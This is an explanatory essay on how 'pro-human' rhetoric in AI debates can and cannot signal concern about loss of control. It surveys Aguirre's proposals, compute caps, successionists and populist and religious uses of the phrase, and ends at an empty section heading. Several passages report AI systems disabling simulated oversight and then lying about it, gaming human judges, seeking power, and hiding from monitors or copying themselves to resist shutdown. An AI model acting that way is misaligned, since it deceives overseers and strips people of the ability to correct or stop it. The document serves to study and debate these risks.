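# "Pro-human" and "anti-human" as a shared language for AI risk advocacy

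## What "pro-human" can mean, and how to tell whether it refers to loss of control

"Pro-human" and "anti-human" are political labels in the dispute over artificial intelligence. Since 2025, AI safety groups, populist politicians and religious leaders have called their opposition to the race for more capable AI "pro-human", and the promoters of that race "anti-human". Some of these speakers are safety advocates, people and groups who campaign mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Their central fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Others who use the labels worry more about wages, children, religious teaching on the body or the wealth of technology companies. A listener cannot tell from the labels alone which of these concerns a speaker has in mind.

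### How people could lose control of an AI system

The argument starts from how developers train AI systems. They score a system's outputs and adjust its internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more common, rather than programming its aims directly, so what the system ends up pursuing can differ from what they wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. First, the score may be a poor measure of the real aim. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

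An agent that misses a coin does no harm, but systems that can plan are more worrying, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps people from interfering. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) uses "power-seeking" in this sense, not to mean political ambition. The argument doesn't assume that the system is malicious or that its developer wants this outcome.

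A system that resists correction causes loss of control only if its resistance succeeds. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for this: the system can undermine control, it tends to use its capabilities that way, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. A system allowed to run code on cloud computers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. It might hide its behaviour from monitors and copy itself to other machines. If operators then noticed and tried to shut it down, regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

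Researchers have observed parts of this sequence in laboratories. Bengio and colleagues describe tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and later made false statements about it. From evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the AI systems of the time could not yet cause loss of control. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reported that behaviour undermining control had become a major practical problem for safety testing.

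Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence from 19 studies and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which is not an estimate of its probability. Many of the studies used artificial settings, and they covered only systems available up to mid-2025, so we can infer little from the rating about the models of late 2026. The rating is still modest, given that the lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the AI race. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible result, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

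They also disagree about what counts as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no common one. Some imply that people have no clear way to regain control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery. A 2025 bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader, covering systems that subvert shutdown and also any that behave contrary to their programming, which, read literally, includes many ordinary faults. Stix and colleagues warn that vague definitions could lead people to raise false alarms. They propose three degrees: deviations that people contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control that does great damage before people contain it, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent.

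Writers also disagree about whether loss of control requires superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin (2026) argues that people can lose varying degrees of control to systems far below that level, and that this has long been possible. Chin reaches this conclusion by defining control very broadly, as the setting and getting of goals. The narrower definition at the start of this section can also apply to systems short of superintelligence, but only if correction fails.

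### Dangers that need no escape

Misuse is harm people do by using AI as a tool. When a criminal gets working malware from a chatbot, the AI system is doing what its user wants. Casper and colleagues set separate research priorities for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health and loss of control, and the remedies also differ. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a biological weapon, but it does little about a system that resists shutdown.

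Job loss can be severe even when AI works exactly as its owners intend. Better control of AI could worsen concentration of power, because the more reliably AI obeys a handful of owners, the less they need anyone else's cooperation. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's harmful beliefs is closer to loss of control, since the company that made it probably did not want that behaviour, but the company can still withdraw the chatbot.

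The boundary is less clear when people give control away. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates "adversarial" cases, where an AI system seeks to undermine human control, from "accidental" ones, which include people growing so dependent on AI that they cannot collectively decide to switch it off. Bengio and colleagues likewise distinguish such "passive" loss of control from the active kind. A speaker who says that humans must stay in charge could mean either. This ambiguity matters for the alliance behind the "pro-human" label, because a union that resists automation may also be resisting the slow handover of decisions, even if none of its members has considered an AI system that resists human control.

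### Frames, and what happens when campaigners extend them

Sociologists have studied for decades how movements choose words that suit more than one audience. They call a way of describing an issue a frame when it sets out what the problem is, who causes it and what should be done. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues, 1986) draws on fieldwork with religious, peace and neighbourhood movements and identifies four ways organisers align their frame with the outlook of possible supporters. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews the research on all four.

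Bridging connects frames that agree on an issue but belong to unconnected groups. West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund did this in the late 1980s with peace, ecology, women's and labour groups. Amplification makes an existing value more vivid, as when a campaigner presents an off-switch for AI as a defence of human dignity. Extension adds concerns that matter to people a movement hopes to recruit. For example, a group that began with loss of control might take up children's use of chatbots. Transformation changes how people understand an issue, so that someone who saw AI as a convenient product comes to see it as a rival.

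A bridging frame is a description that links groups that share a grievance but have different beliefs and organisations. "Pro-human" can link a Baptist pastor and a computer scientist who both object to machines that nobody can switch off. If the pastor objects to brain implants and the scientist does not, the word no longer describes a grievance they share. The campaign then has to leave implants out or extend its frame to cover them.

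Campaigners have good reasons to extend the "pro-human" frame beyond loss of control. Benford and Snow report a hypothesis from the German case that a frame covering more problems can reach more groups, provided the problems connect plausibly. *What strikes the responsive chord* (Ketelaars, 2016) found that frames resonated more with protest participants when they touched everyday life than when they were abstract, technical or distant, and more when they blamed a specific person or organisation. The finding may not apply to the general public, who are less likely to be at protests. Still, loss of control is a very abstract and technical grievance, while harm to a child from a named company's chatbot is concrete and gives people a specific organisation to blame.

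The drawback shows up in what the movement then asks for. According to Benford and Snow, a movement's account of a problem's cause tends to limit which remedies seem reasonable. Peace groups in the 1980s agreed that nuclear war was a danger but disagreed over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or the superpowers. The quarrel was understandably bitter, since an arms treaty would hardly satisfy someone who blamed capitalism.

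The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a campaign begins with the claim that nobody knows how to control superintelligence. The demand that follows is a ban on building it until somebody does, which would not affect medical software or warehouse robots. Suppose the campaign then recruits people who object to machines taking jobs. They will want limits on warehouse robots, however safe, and a scientific breakthrough in controlling AI would not address their complaint. Legislators could also satisfy them with a tax on automation while work on superintelligence continued. Here, "drift" means such a change in what a shared phrase is used to oppose, away from the danger its first users had in mind.

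Leaders cannot always stop a movement's members from extending its frame. Benford and Snow cite research on the US labour movement of 1866 to 1886 showing that members can do this, and that it causes instability when leaders dislike the new version. They also report that extending a frame tends to set off disputes within the movement about ideological purity and turf.

### Six meanings of "pro-human"

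"Pro-human" has at least six meanings, and what speakers call "anti-human" changes with each. The last column of the table shows whether the speaker's complaint would disappear if people could always correct and stop every AI system.

| What "pro-human" defends | What "anti-human" condemns | Would reliable human control of AI settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human survival | Projects that could kill everyone, and successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity | Only in part, since people could still use AI to make weapons |
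| Human control | Systems that people cannot correct or shut down | Yes, unless the speaker also objects to delegating decisions by choice |
| Human work | Replacing employees with software and robots | No |
| Human relationships | Chatbots in the place of friends, parents or clergy | No |
| Unaltered human nature | Transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human biological limits | No, and the technology need not involve AI |
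| Rule by people at large | Rule by the few who own the machines | No, since obedient AI could strengthen the owners |

Speakers seldom keep these meanings apart, and the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists them together. In the institute's press release, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies described a "Pro-Human future" as one in which AI works for the good of the family, the American worker and the common good. His description covers work and family life but doesn't mention human control of AI, although the principles he was endorsing include it.

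The word "replacement" makes this mixture of meanings harder to notice, because it can refer to an employer replacing a cashier with a machine or to machines replacing the human species, which a successionist would accept. When the Future of Life Institute published a poll of US voters in March 2026, it contrasted a "pro-human" future with an AI race "focused on human replacement". A voter can reject "human replacement" while thinking only about jobs.

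Another difficulty is that "anti-human" suggests hostile intent. The label fits successionists, who accept the end of humanity. It fits the argument about loss of control less well, because that argument holds even if every developer wishes people well but fails to make a system controllable. Views on transhumanism are also separate from views on superintelligence, since someone can favour brain implants and still want superintelligence banned, or oppose implants and have no view on superintelligence.

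### Five questions for reading a "pro-human" text

The following questions are this reference's own reading aid, not an established research method.

1. Do the authors name AI systems escaping human control?
2. Do they single out superintelligence or highly autonomous systems?
3. Do they ask for a measure that would reduce that danger?
4. Do they accept AI that people can control?
5. Do they object to human enhancement or automation as such?

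A text refers to loss of control if the answers to the first and third questions are yes. A yes to the second makes the reference more precise. The second question includes "highly autonomous" because, as Stix and colleagues found, not every account of loss of control requires superintelligence. The last two questions show whether the text also contains a wider objection to technology, which can appear alongside a clear warning about control.

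The third question is not enough on its own. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of AI data centres across the United States until Congress protected workers, consumers and the environment. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?* listed existential risk, environmental damage and electricity costs among the reasons for the halt. Such a halt might slow the training of dangerous systems whatever its supporters' reasons, so a reader has to look at those reasons as well.

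For the fourth question, the usual sign is support for tool AI, which is built to assist people under their control, without broad independent action. The words "as such" matter in the fifth question because someone can oppose one kind of automation on grounds of control without opposing all automation. For example, they may oppose letting AI systems design their own successors because people might lose the ability to supervise the result. Opposition to self-checkout machines is not based on that concern.

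Two invented slogans show how to apply the questions. The first, "Pro-human means no superintelligence that we can't shut down," passes. It names the failure of control and the kind of system involved, and it implies a prohibition that would reduce the danger. It also allows AI that people can shut down and contains no complaint about enhancement or automation.

The second, "Pro-human means no machines in our jobs or our bodies," fails the test because it doesn't concern systems escaping control, and it rules out machines whether or not people can control them. A law along these lines might shrink the market for AI and so slow its development somewhat, but a laboratory could still build a superintelligence that escaped control without first taking anyone's job. The slogan may still be right about work or implants, and the person holding the placard may also fear loss of control.

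## How safety advocates came to speak of a human future, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories asked whether people should automate away every job, build nonhuman minds that might replace them and risk losing control of civilisation. The letter already combined concerns about work, replacement and control, but its slogan was a long "AI summer" that everyone could enjoy after a pause.

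Over the next two years Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, arrived at a different slogan by retitling an essay he first posted in November 2023. By February 2024 its title was *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. In September 2024 he presented the idea positively, as a way to keep the future human, and in March 2025 he made that phrase the title, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

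"Inhuman" can mean cruel as well as without humans, and it describes only what to avoid. The later title emphasizes a value by naming something to protect. The threat appears in the subtitle, which says that we should close the gates to AGI and superintelligence.

The title became friendlier, and the argument changed too. In September 2024 Aguirre opposed "superhuman general-purpose AI", and his main measure was a limit on computing power. By March 2025 he also wanted to stop systems at about the level of human experts if they could act on their own. He added legal liability, licensing and a long account of what to build instead. But he loosened the computing limits, allowing ten times as much computation for training a system and ten thousand times as much per second for running it.

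### What Aguirre wants to prevent

AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence. Aguirre instead uses each letter for a separate property and argues that the danger is greatest when a system is strong in all three.

- **Autonomy** means carrying out long tasks or complex actions in the world without much human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots have it.
- **Generality** means handling a wide range of tasks, including ones the developers did not train for. GPT-4 had it, but in Aguirre's classification it was weak in both autonomy and intelligence.
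- **Intelligence** means matching human experts at the tasks a system does best, and across a broad range of tasks if the system is general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, qualifies despite being narrow.

He expects people to lose control of systems that combine all three. He gives several reasons so that his conclusion will still hold if engineers solve some of the problems.

The most familiar reason is that nobody knows how to make such a system care about what people want. Developers can reward it for saying the right things, but it could say them without caring, just as a psychopath can do what others consider right when it suits him. Aguirre compares the drive for power to the behaviour of companies. A firm that wants only profit may still seek political influence to weaken regulation, or hide research showing that its product does harm.

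Even if engineers made AGI perfectly obedient, rival governments would see its owner's advantage as a threat to their existence and would want to steal or destroy the system. Aguirre thinks a race under these conditions can end in four ways: the parties stop, one wins and somehow stops the rest, they destroy each other's capacity to race, or they all continue to superintelligence. He considers a clean victory implausible because the losers would have strong reason to attack first. A reader could accept this argument about war between people without believing that any AI system would disobey.

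Competition also pushes people to hand over decisions to AI. A chief executive whose rivals follow fast, reliable AI advice would fall behind by ignoring it, and may end up doing little more than clicking "yes, go ahead". Aguirre treats this passive loss of control as part of the same danger, although nobody in his example has tried and failed to shut down an AI system.

The last step is from AGI to superintelligence, which Aguirre expects because capable systems could design better ones. He asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster. He argues that a person in charge of a superintelligence would be in a worse position, like a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not understand what the company was doing. He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety,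 a principle from the study of control systems. As Aguirre roughly puts it, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has ways to vary.

Ashby's law supports Aguirre's argument less than the fern example suggests. A thermostat can control a room's temperature without controlling each molecule of air, because the owner cares only about the temperature. An off-switch with just two positions would be enough if the system could not interfere with it. So the argument still depends heavily on the claim that a superintelligence would resist correction and would be better at resisting than we are at correcting it. Aguirre says that its uncontrollability "approaches" a mathematical fact, but concedes that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics.

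He uses the fern again to argue against having each generation of AI align the next. The fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each handover may seem to work, but whether the company looks after the fern will depend on what its executives and shareholders care about.

### Limits on computing, and who would enforce them

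Aguirre's proposals rely on counting floating-point operations, or FLOP, the basic calculations that AI chips perform. Training a large model takes an enormous number of them, so the total is a rough measure of capability that regulators can check.

| Measure | Threshold | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in operation | Developers report their computing to a regulator, at first in quarterly estimates and later with cryptographic proof |
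| Hard cap | 10²⁷ FLOP in total, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Governments prohibit anything larger until they agree internationally to raise the cap |
| Strict liability | Strong autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Everyone responsible for building or hosting the system answers for the harm it does, even without fault |
| Licensing | Rises with the number of strong properties | With two, developers register before training and pass independent audits before release; with all three, they need approval before training and a guaranteed limit on risk before release |

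The reporting threshold for operation corresponds to about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, by Aguirre's estimate, so the cap corresponds to about 100,000. A cluster running at the capped speed would use up the training allowance in about four months. As of March 2025, no developer had used that much computation for a single system.

Developers would have to count all the computing behind an output. If they trained a small model on text from a large one, they would add the computing used to train the large model to the total. Otherwise a company could stay under the cap by copying the abilities of a bigger system into a smaller one.

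Aguirre admits that the cap is crude and too high to stop every dangerous AGI, so he relies on liability to stop the rest. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably controllable, or that it used less than a tenth of the computing the cap allows. He hopes that companies would then choose not to build full AGI. But his licensing rules are less absolute than the essay's heading "we must not build AGI", because they would allow full AGI below the cap if a developer could guarantee a low risk of major harm and fit an off-switch that nobody could remove.

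Enforcement would begin with the chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced ones, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them, so governments would need the cooperation of only a few firms. Each chip can carry a secret cryptographic key and be designed to work only with permission from a "governor", by default the company that sold it. The governor would license a small amount of computation at a time and could switch off a model by withholding the next licence. It could also check where a chip was by timing its replies, since no signal travels faster than light. Other controls would limit the size of a cluster by restricting which chips could connect to each other.

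The United States would go first, asking companies to stop training runs above the cap, then within about a year requiring them to register large runs and get permission to operate large clusters. A treaty with China and other countries that make advanced chips would follow, along with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if researchers found convincing safety guarantees.

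The cap on computation would probably have to fall quickly. Aguirre cites research on image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could do with 10²⁷ FLOP what had required about 10²⁹ at the start. Cheaper hardware would also bring a growing number of ordinary computers under the rules. Aguirre acknowledges both problems and presents the cap as a way to gain time.

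### What he would build instead

Aguirre's alternative is tool AI. He would require that people make the important decisions themselves and that whatever a system does on its own come with a guarantee, by which he means a probability of failure and a reason to believe the number. Engineers already work this way on other safety-critical machines. For AI, he hopes for mathematical proofs that a program has certain properties, for example that a human can shut it down.

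Tool AI can still hurt people. Aguirre compares it to a chainsaw, and AGI to a pet tiger. He expects tool AI to bring more scams and manipulation, and large job losses over a period of years. His answer to whether society can manage this is a "clear...maybe". His remedies include a basic income, public ownership of part of the AI industry, payment for the people whose data trains the models, and AI assistants with a legal duty of loyalty to their users.

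The boundary is the weak point. Aguirre says in a footnote that pushing hard on one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A company could sell a passive adviser, and its customers could turn it into an agent. The competitive pressure he describes among chief executives would give those customers a motive.

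Aguirre does not oppose technology in general. He wants the US government to fund an "Apollo project" for secure and controllable AI instead of a "Manhattan project" for AGI. He counts slower progress towards immortality and a cure for every disease as "a real cost" of his plan. In the September 2024 version, he wrote that it was hard to argue against much longer lives for those who choose them, and he said human upgrades and mind uploading had huge potential benefits and immense risks. These views offer little support for religious objections to transhumanism.

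He also writes that humanity might one day build controllable AGI, or even decide that machines should run the world, provided that people choose this after a global discussion and with a much deeper understanding of AI. This openness matters for his relations with other safety advocates, some of whom reject any permanent restriction of AI to tools.

### *Control Inversion*

In his March 2025 essay, Aguirre described the rivalry between the United States and China as a race to decide "which nation superintelligence gets first". He built his next essay, *Control Inversion*, around that idea. The *Executive summary* on the first essay's website announced it with a subtitle saying that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it.

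*Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) defines "meaningful human control" as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. It argues that people could not control a superintelligence in this way, because they would be competing against a faster and more strategic opponent. Even a perfectly aligned system would think too quickly and intricately for people to direct it. The paper also argues that companies and governments in a race would neglect whatever safeguards did exist.

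Aguirre's case depends heavily on whether control requires all five. Executives and ministers rarely understand everything their organisations do, but most of us would still say they have some control if they can reverse a decision or close a department. A developer might likewise consider an emergency shutdown that worked every time to be enough. To answer that developer, Aguirre needs the argument about a stronger opponent, because the point about speed and complexity shows only that people could not follow what the system was doing before they turned it off.

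Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, featured the essay in his newsletter, Import AI, and said it "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety". The argument also suits people who care little about humanity in general. A politician who wants their country to win the AI race, or an investor who wants their company to win it, has a selfish reason to stop if the AI would take power away from whoever built it. The argument doesn't require anyone to be "anti-human". In March, Aguirre had said that AI companies were taking part in the potential overthrow of the world's governments "even if this is not their intention".

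### People who would accept a successor

Several successionists, the people whom "anti-human" literally describes, have defended their view in public.

The best known is Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he told his audience to prepare for the transition and not resist it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no single authority or shared view about how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concluded that succession to AI, or to people augmented by technology, was inevitable.

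Sutton treated whether this outcome is inevitable and whether it is good as separate questions. He suggested that people could choose to see AI systems as their offspring and take pride in them, or to regard them with horror. He did not call for anyone's death, and some listeners might consider his "augmented" people human. Aguirre disagrees chiefly with the first step of Sutton's argument. He accepts that no institution today could safely hold the power such AI would bring, but he thinks countries can agree not to build it, as the superpowers agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals.

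Other successionists go further on the moral question. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in a 2017 article, "In Defense of Artificial Replacement", that if we could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free the planet's resources for them. Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who writes about AI, looks for a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would prefer it to govern in their place. The founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement for faster technological progress, wrote in 2022 that they had no particular allegiance to biological life as the basis for intelligence.

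There is little evidence on how many people would accept human extinction from AI. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who works on extinction risk, has recalled that more than 5% of the AI professionals he discussed it with thought it morally acceptable, and that about another 5% thought it would be good. People who debate extinction with a specialist are not a random sample, and some may have been arguing for enjoyment. A reasonable guess is that a few per cent of AI professionals hold one of these views. Even if Critch's figures were representative, the great majority of the industry would not be literally "anti-human". OpenAI, for example, describes its mission as making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

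### What the title tells someone who has not read the essay

Aguirre's essay meets the test for referring to loss of control because he names the danger and proposes measures against it. He singles out a particular kind of system, accepts AI that people can control, and does not object to enhancement or automation as such.

The four-word title meets none of these conditions. It doesn't mention AI, let alone a system that escapes control. A reader might take it as a defence of jobs, the natural body or friendship between people. The subtitle helps a lot by naming AGI and superintelligence and promising something to build instead. The chapter summaries on the *Keep the Future Human* website say that AI must remain "a human tool", but not that people might become unable to correct or stop it. Because the full essay takes two to three hours to read, by the site's estimate, far more people will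 probably see the title than follow the argument.

Readers who see a wider complaint in the title have some grounds for it. In the September 2024 version, Aguirre listed ten dangers before superintelligence, among them unemployment, mass surveillance and the end of human culture. He also described two ways AI could replace people, in what they do and in what they are, "as architects of civilization and the future". Both fit the title, but the case for banning superintelligence depends mainly on the second. Workers who took the title as a promise to protect their jobs would learn, well into the essay, that Aguirre expects tool AI to displace many workers too and proposes a basic income for them.

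## How populists and religious conservatives came to the same words, up to the October 2025 superintelligence statement

Aguirre came to "keep the future human" through an argument about uncontrollable machines. On the American populist right, a similar vocabulary grew out of hostility to transhumanism. Its leading writer, Joe Allen, published *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* in 2023, with a foreword by Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

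### Joe Allen, Steve Bannon and *War Room*

Allen studied cognitive science and human evolution as they relate to religion, worked as a rigger in concert arenas, and became transhumanism editor of Bannon's podcast, *War Room*, according to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*.

He defines transhumanism broadly. In a passage quoted in CBN's *'Digital Abomination'*, he calls it "the great merger of humankind with the Machine". He says this merger now consists of billions of people using smartphones and will later connect their brains to AI. He told Blaze Media that transhumanism is the drive to use science and technology "to go beyond the human".

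The danger Allen describes is that people will be joined to machines, which would happen even with a brain implant that did exactly what its wearer wanted. This differs from the danger of losing control of an AI system, which could kill people without merging with any of them.

Allen's circle also talked about dangerous AI. *Resist the Technocracy!*, an account in the Christian magazine Salvo of two *War Room* broadcasts against Elon Musk, lists what Musk supposedly foresees, including an automated workforce, a god-like AI that will threaten humanity, and a brain chip to protect us from it. Job loss, uncontrolled AI and human enhancement appear together here, but objections to the last two can conflict, because someone who worried only about uncontrolled AI would have a reason to want a chip that really did protect people from it.

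Bannon mainly objected to the people building the technology. Media Matters' *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory* quotes an early broadcast in which he said that "the technocratic elite" wanted eternal life because its members were atheists and materialists. He recommended Yuval Noah Harari's book *Homo Deus* as a guide to their plans, although Harari had been careful not to predict that anyone would overcome death.

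By June 2025 he had extended the complaint to AI. Salon (2025) reported a broadcast in which he called the leaders of AI companies "the four horsemen of the apocalypse" and said that AI would bring the most radical change in human history. He said that "the most irresponsible people" were bringing it about to live for ever and to gain money and power, and that "it must be stopped". The argument about loss of control, by contrast, does not depend on the developers' motives.

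Allen told Salon that Bannon was probably sincere in calling transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit, though he did not mean the horsemen literally. Allen also described a large group of traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims with "enormous apprehension" about AI. Salon gave lost jobs, surveillance and blasphemy as possible reasons.

### The National Conservatism conference, September 2025

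These ideas reached a more powerful audience at the fifth National Conservatism conference in Washington, where members of the Trump administration mixed with activists and intellectuals. Nearly half the panels dealt with technology, Nguyen reported in The Verge article *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*.

Hawley, the Republican senator from Missouri, gave the most detailed speech. He began with Gilgamesh, the king in Mesopotamian legend who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. Hawley called the serpent an "anti-human symbol of chaos and evil". He then argued that technology leaders pursue AI less to make money than to escape death and the body.

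Hawley then turned to class, quoting the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took "a few of us" to mean an elite. He said transhumanists want to overcome common limits and common weaknesses, and that this "means replacing common people". He argued that AI would replace them, giving the example of 3.5 million truck drivers, whom he expected self-driving vehicles to put out of work almost at once. He also warned of genetically modified people ruling over everyone else.

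Hawley's argument is weakest where he moves from overcoming human limits to replacing people. Antibiotics, for example, overcame some of our vulnerability to infection without replacing people. But he could drop that step and still object to mass unemployment. He also said that AI was fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe".

Most of his proposals concern work and family life. He wanted only humans to drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment. He also wanted companies to report each time they replace a worker with a machine, people to be able to sue over the use of their data, and chatbots to meet strict standards for children. One proposal, that the government inspect all frontier AI systems, could help with loss of control, though his stated reason was to understand what the "tech titans" planned to build and deploy.

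Hawley did not mention AI escaping human control in the prepared text. He referred to superintelligence once, as a stage on the way to people living "infinitely in the cloud". But the bill he introduced that year with Senator Blumenthal covers systems that subvert shutdown, so he had thought about the problem. He presumably judged that work, children and the body would matter more to this audience.

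Other speakers focused less on AI than on the human body. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute opened the conference by saying that "there is no such thing as a transhuman conservative". The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) also records her advice that young men who liked the idea of gene-edited, lab-grown babies should throw away their phones and talk to more girls.

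Michael Toscano, who later endorsed the institute's Pro-Human Declaration, objected to what families would have to give up to beat China. He suggested that conservatives learn from labour unions, which have long experience of confronting new machines. The proposal was odd for a right-wing conference, but it fit his grievance about work.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, combined all three objections. Nguyen watched him tell an executive of the software company Palantir that AI developers were transhumanists who wanted mass unemployment and saw humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system, so he was accusing them of successionism. Miller's own talk began with the risk that AI systems beyond human control would exterminate humanity, and he called for a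 worldwide halt to superintelligence. But he spent most of the talk on education, work, marriage and religion, an approach sociologists would call frame extension. He was open about doing this because he had found that many people were unconcerned about extinction.

Bannon, who closed the conference, said AI could have "tremendous upsides" but compared it to a bottomless pit with a downside that nobody understood. That downside could include loss of control, though he went straight on to say that he didn't want people in Silicon Valley, whose loyalty to the United States he doubted, making decisions for Americans. The Daily Signal's summary of his speech doesn't mention AI and focuses on his demand to cut economic ties with China.

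Some conservatives disliked the whole approach. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI and also spoke at the conference, told Nguyen that a reasonable discussion about making chatbots safer for children was possible, but not with someone whose real aim is a "religious war against technology and technologists". A writer in The American Conservative called transhumanism a "fringe notion" that conservatives had promoted to replace communism as their great enemy. This is a fair criticism of Hawley, who attributed transhumanism to "untold numbers" of technologists without offering a figure. But the number of transhumanists has no bearing on whether people could control a superintelligence.

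### Religious teaching on human dignity

Churches had their own reasons to defend humanity. Christianity Today (2019) reported that about 65 evangelical leaders had endorsed a statement of principles on AI from the Southern Baptist Convention's public-policy arm. The leaders wanted churches to think about the technology before it affected their communities.

The fullest Catholic text of the period is *Antiqua et Nova* ("ancient and new", referring to wisdom), a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025. It starts from the belief that God made people in his image and that intelligence is part of this likeness. It describes human intelligence as belonging to the whole person, including the body, relationships with others and the search for truth. It describes AI as intelligent only in a functional sense, because engineers judge AI by whether its outputs are suitable, however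 it produces them. In the Vatican's view, AI can therefore perform tasks without being able to think.

A believer could accept all of this and have no opinion about loss of control. The argument about loss of control also does not require machines to think in the Vatican's sense. The agent that went to the wrong place for a coin was not searching for truth, and a system would not need to search for truth to stop people from shutting it down.

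The note's ninth paragraph does mention AGI, superintelligence and "super-longevity". It says some people fear these could "one day eclipse the human person", while others welcome the change. "Eclipse" might mean that AI takes control from people, or that people come to seem less valuable beside it.

The strongest language about survival concerns weapons. Independent Catholic News quotes a passage that calls autonomous weapons an "existential risk" because they could act in ways that threaten the survival of entire regions. Christian Today's *Vatican sees dangers in AI* (2025) quotes the next lines, about technologies that give war "an uncontrollable destructive power" over civilians. A weapon that selects its own targets might escape its commander's control, or it might do exactly what the commander wants, which would be misuse.

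The Vatican's note encourages science and describes human inventiveness as a gift from God, but the Vatican worries that people will worship what they have made. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* quotes a passage that calls it idolatry to put a human artefact in God's place and warns that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can at least seem to speak.

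### The evangelical letter of May 2025

American evangelicals were the first of these groups to put loss of control in plain words. On 21 May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two ministers with ties to Trump, sent him an open letter that other Christians also signed. They wanted the country to develop powerful AI tools rapidly, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The Future of Life Institute has the text on its website as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025).

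That sentence is very close to Aguirre's distinction between tool AI and AGI, probably not by coincidence. Perrigo reported that representatives of the institute shared the letter with journalists, though it isn't clear who drafted the sentence. Either way, by May 2025 religious and safety advocates were no longer developing their vocabularies separately.

The rest of the letter is much further from Aguirre's views. "There is no alternative. We must win," the signatories wrote of the AI race, and they hoped the AI revolution would accelerate responsibly rather than slow down. Their main request was for an advisory council that would include people of faith and ethicists. They also wrote that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary. They did not explain how the United States could win a race whose leading companies say they are working toward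 the machines the signatories oppose.

Moore gave a more political reason for concern in an interview with the news agency Agence France-Presse, which Business Report (2025) carried. He said it was "very perilous" when individuals assumed "godlike powers" to make decisions for everyone else. Bannon and Hawley could have said the same. The new pope, Leo XIV, had spoken that month of AI's challenge to "human dignity, justice and labour", a year before his encyclical.

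### What the October 2025 Statement demands

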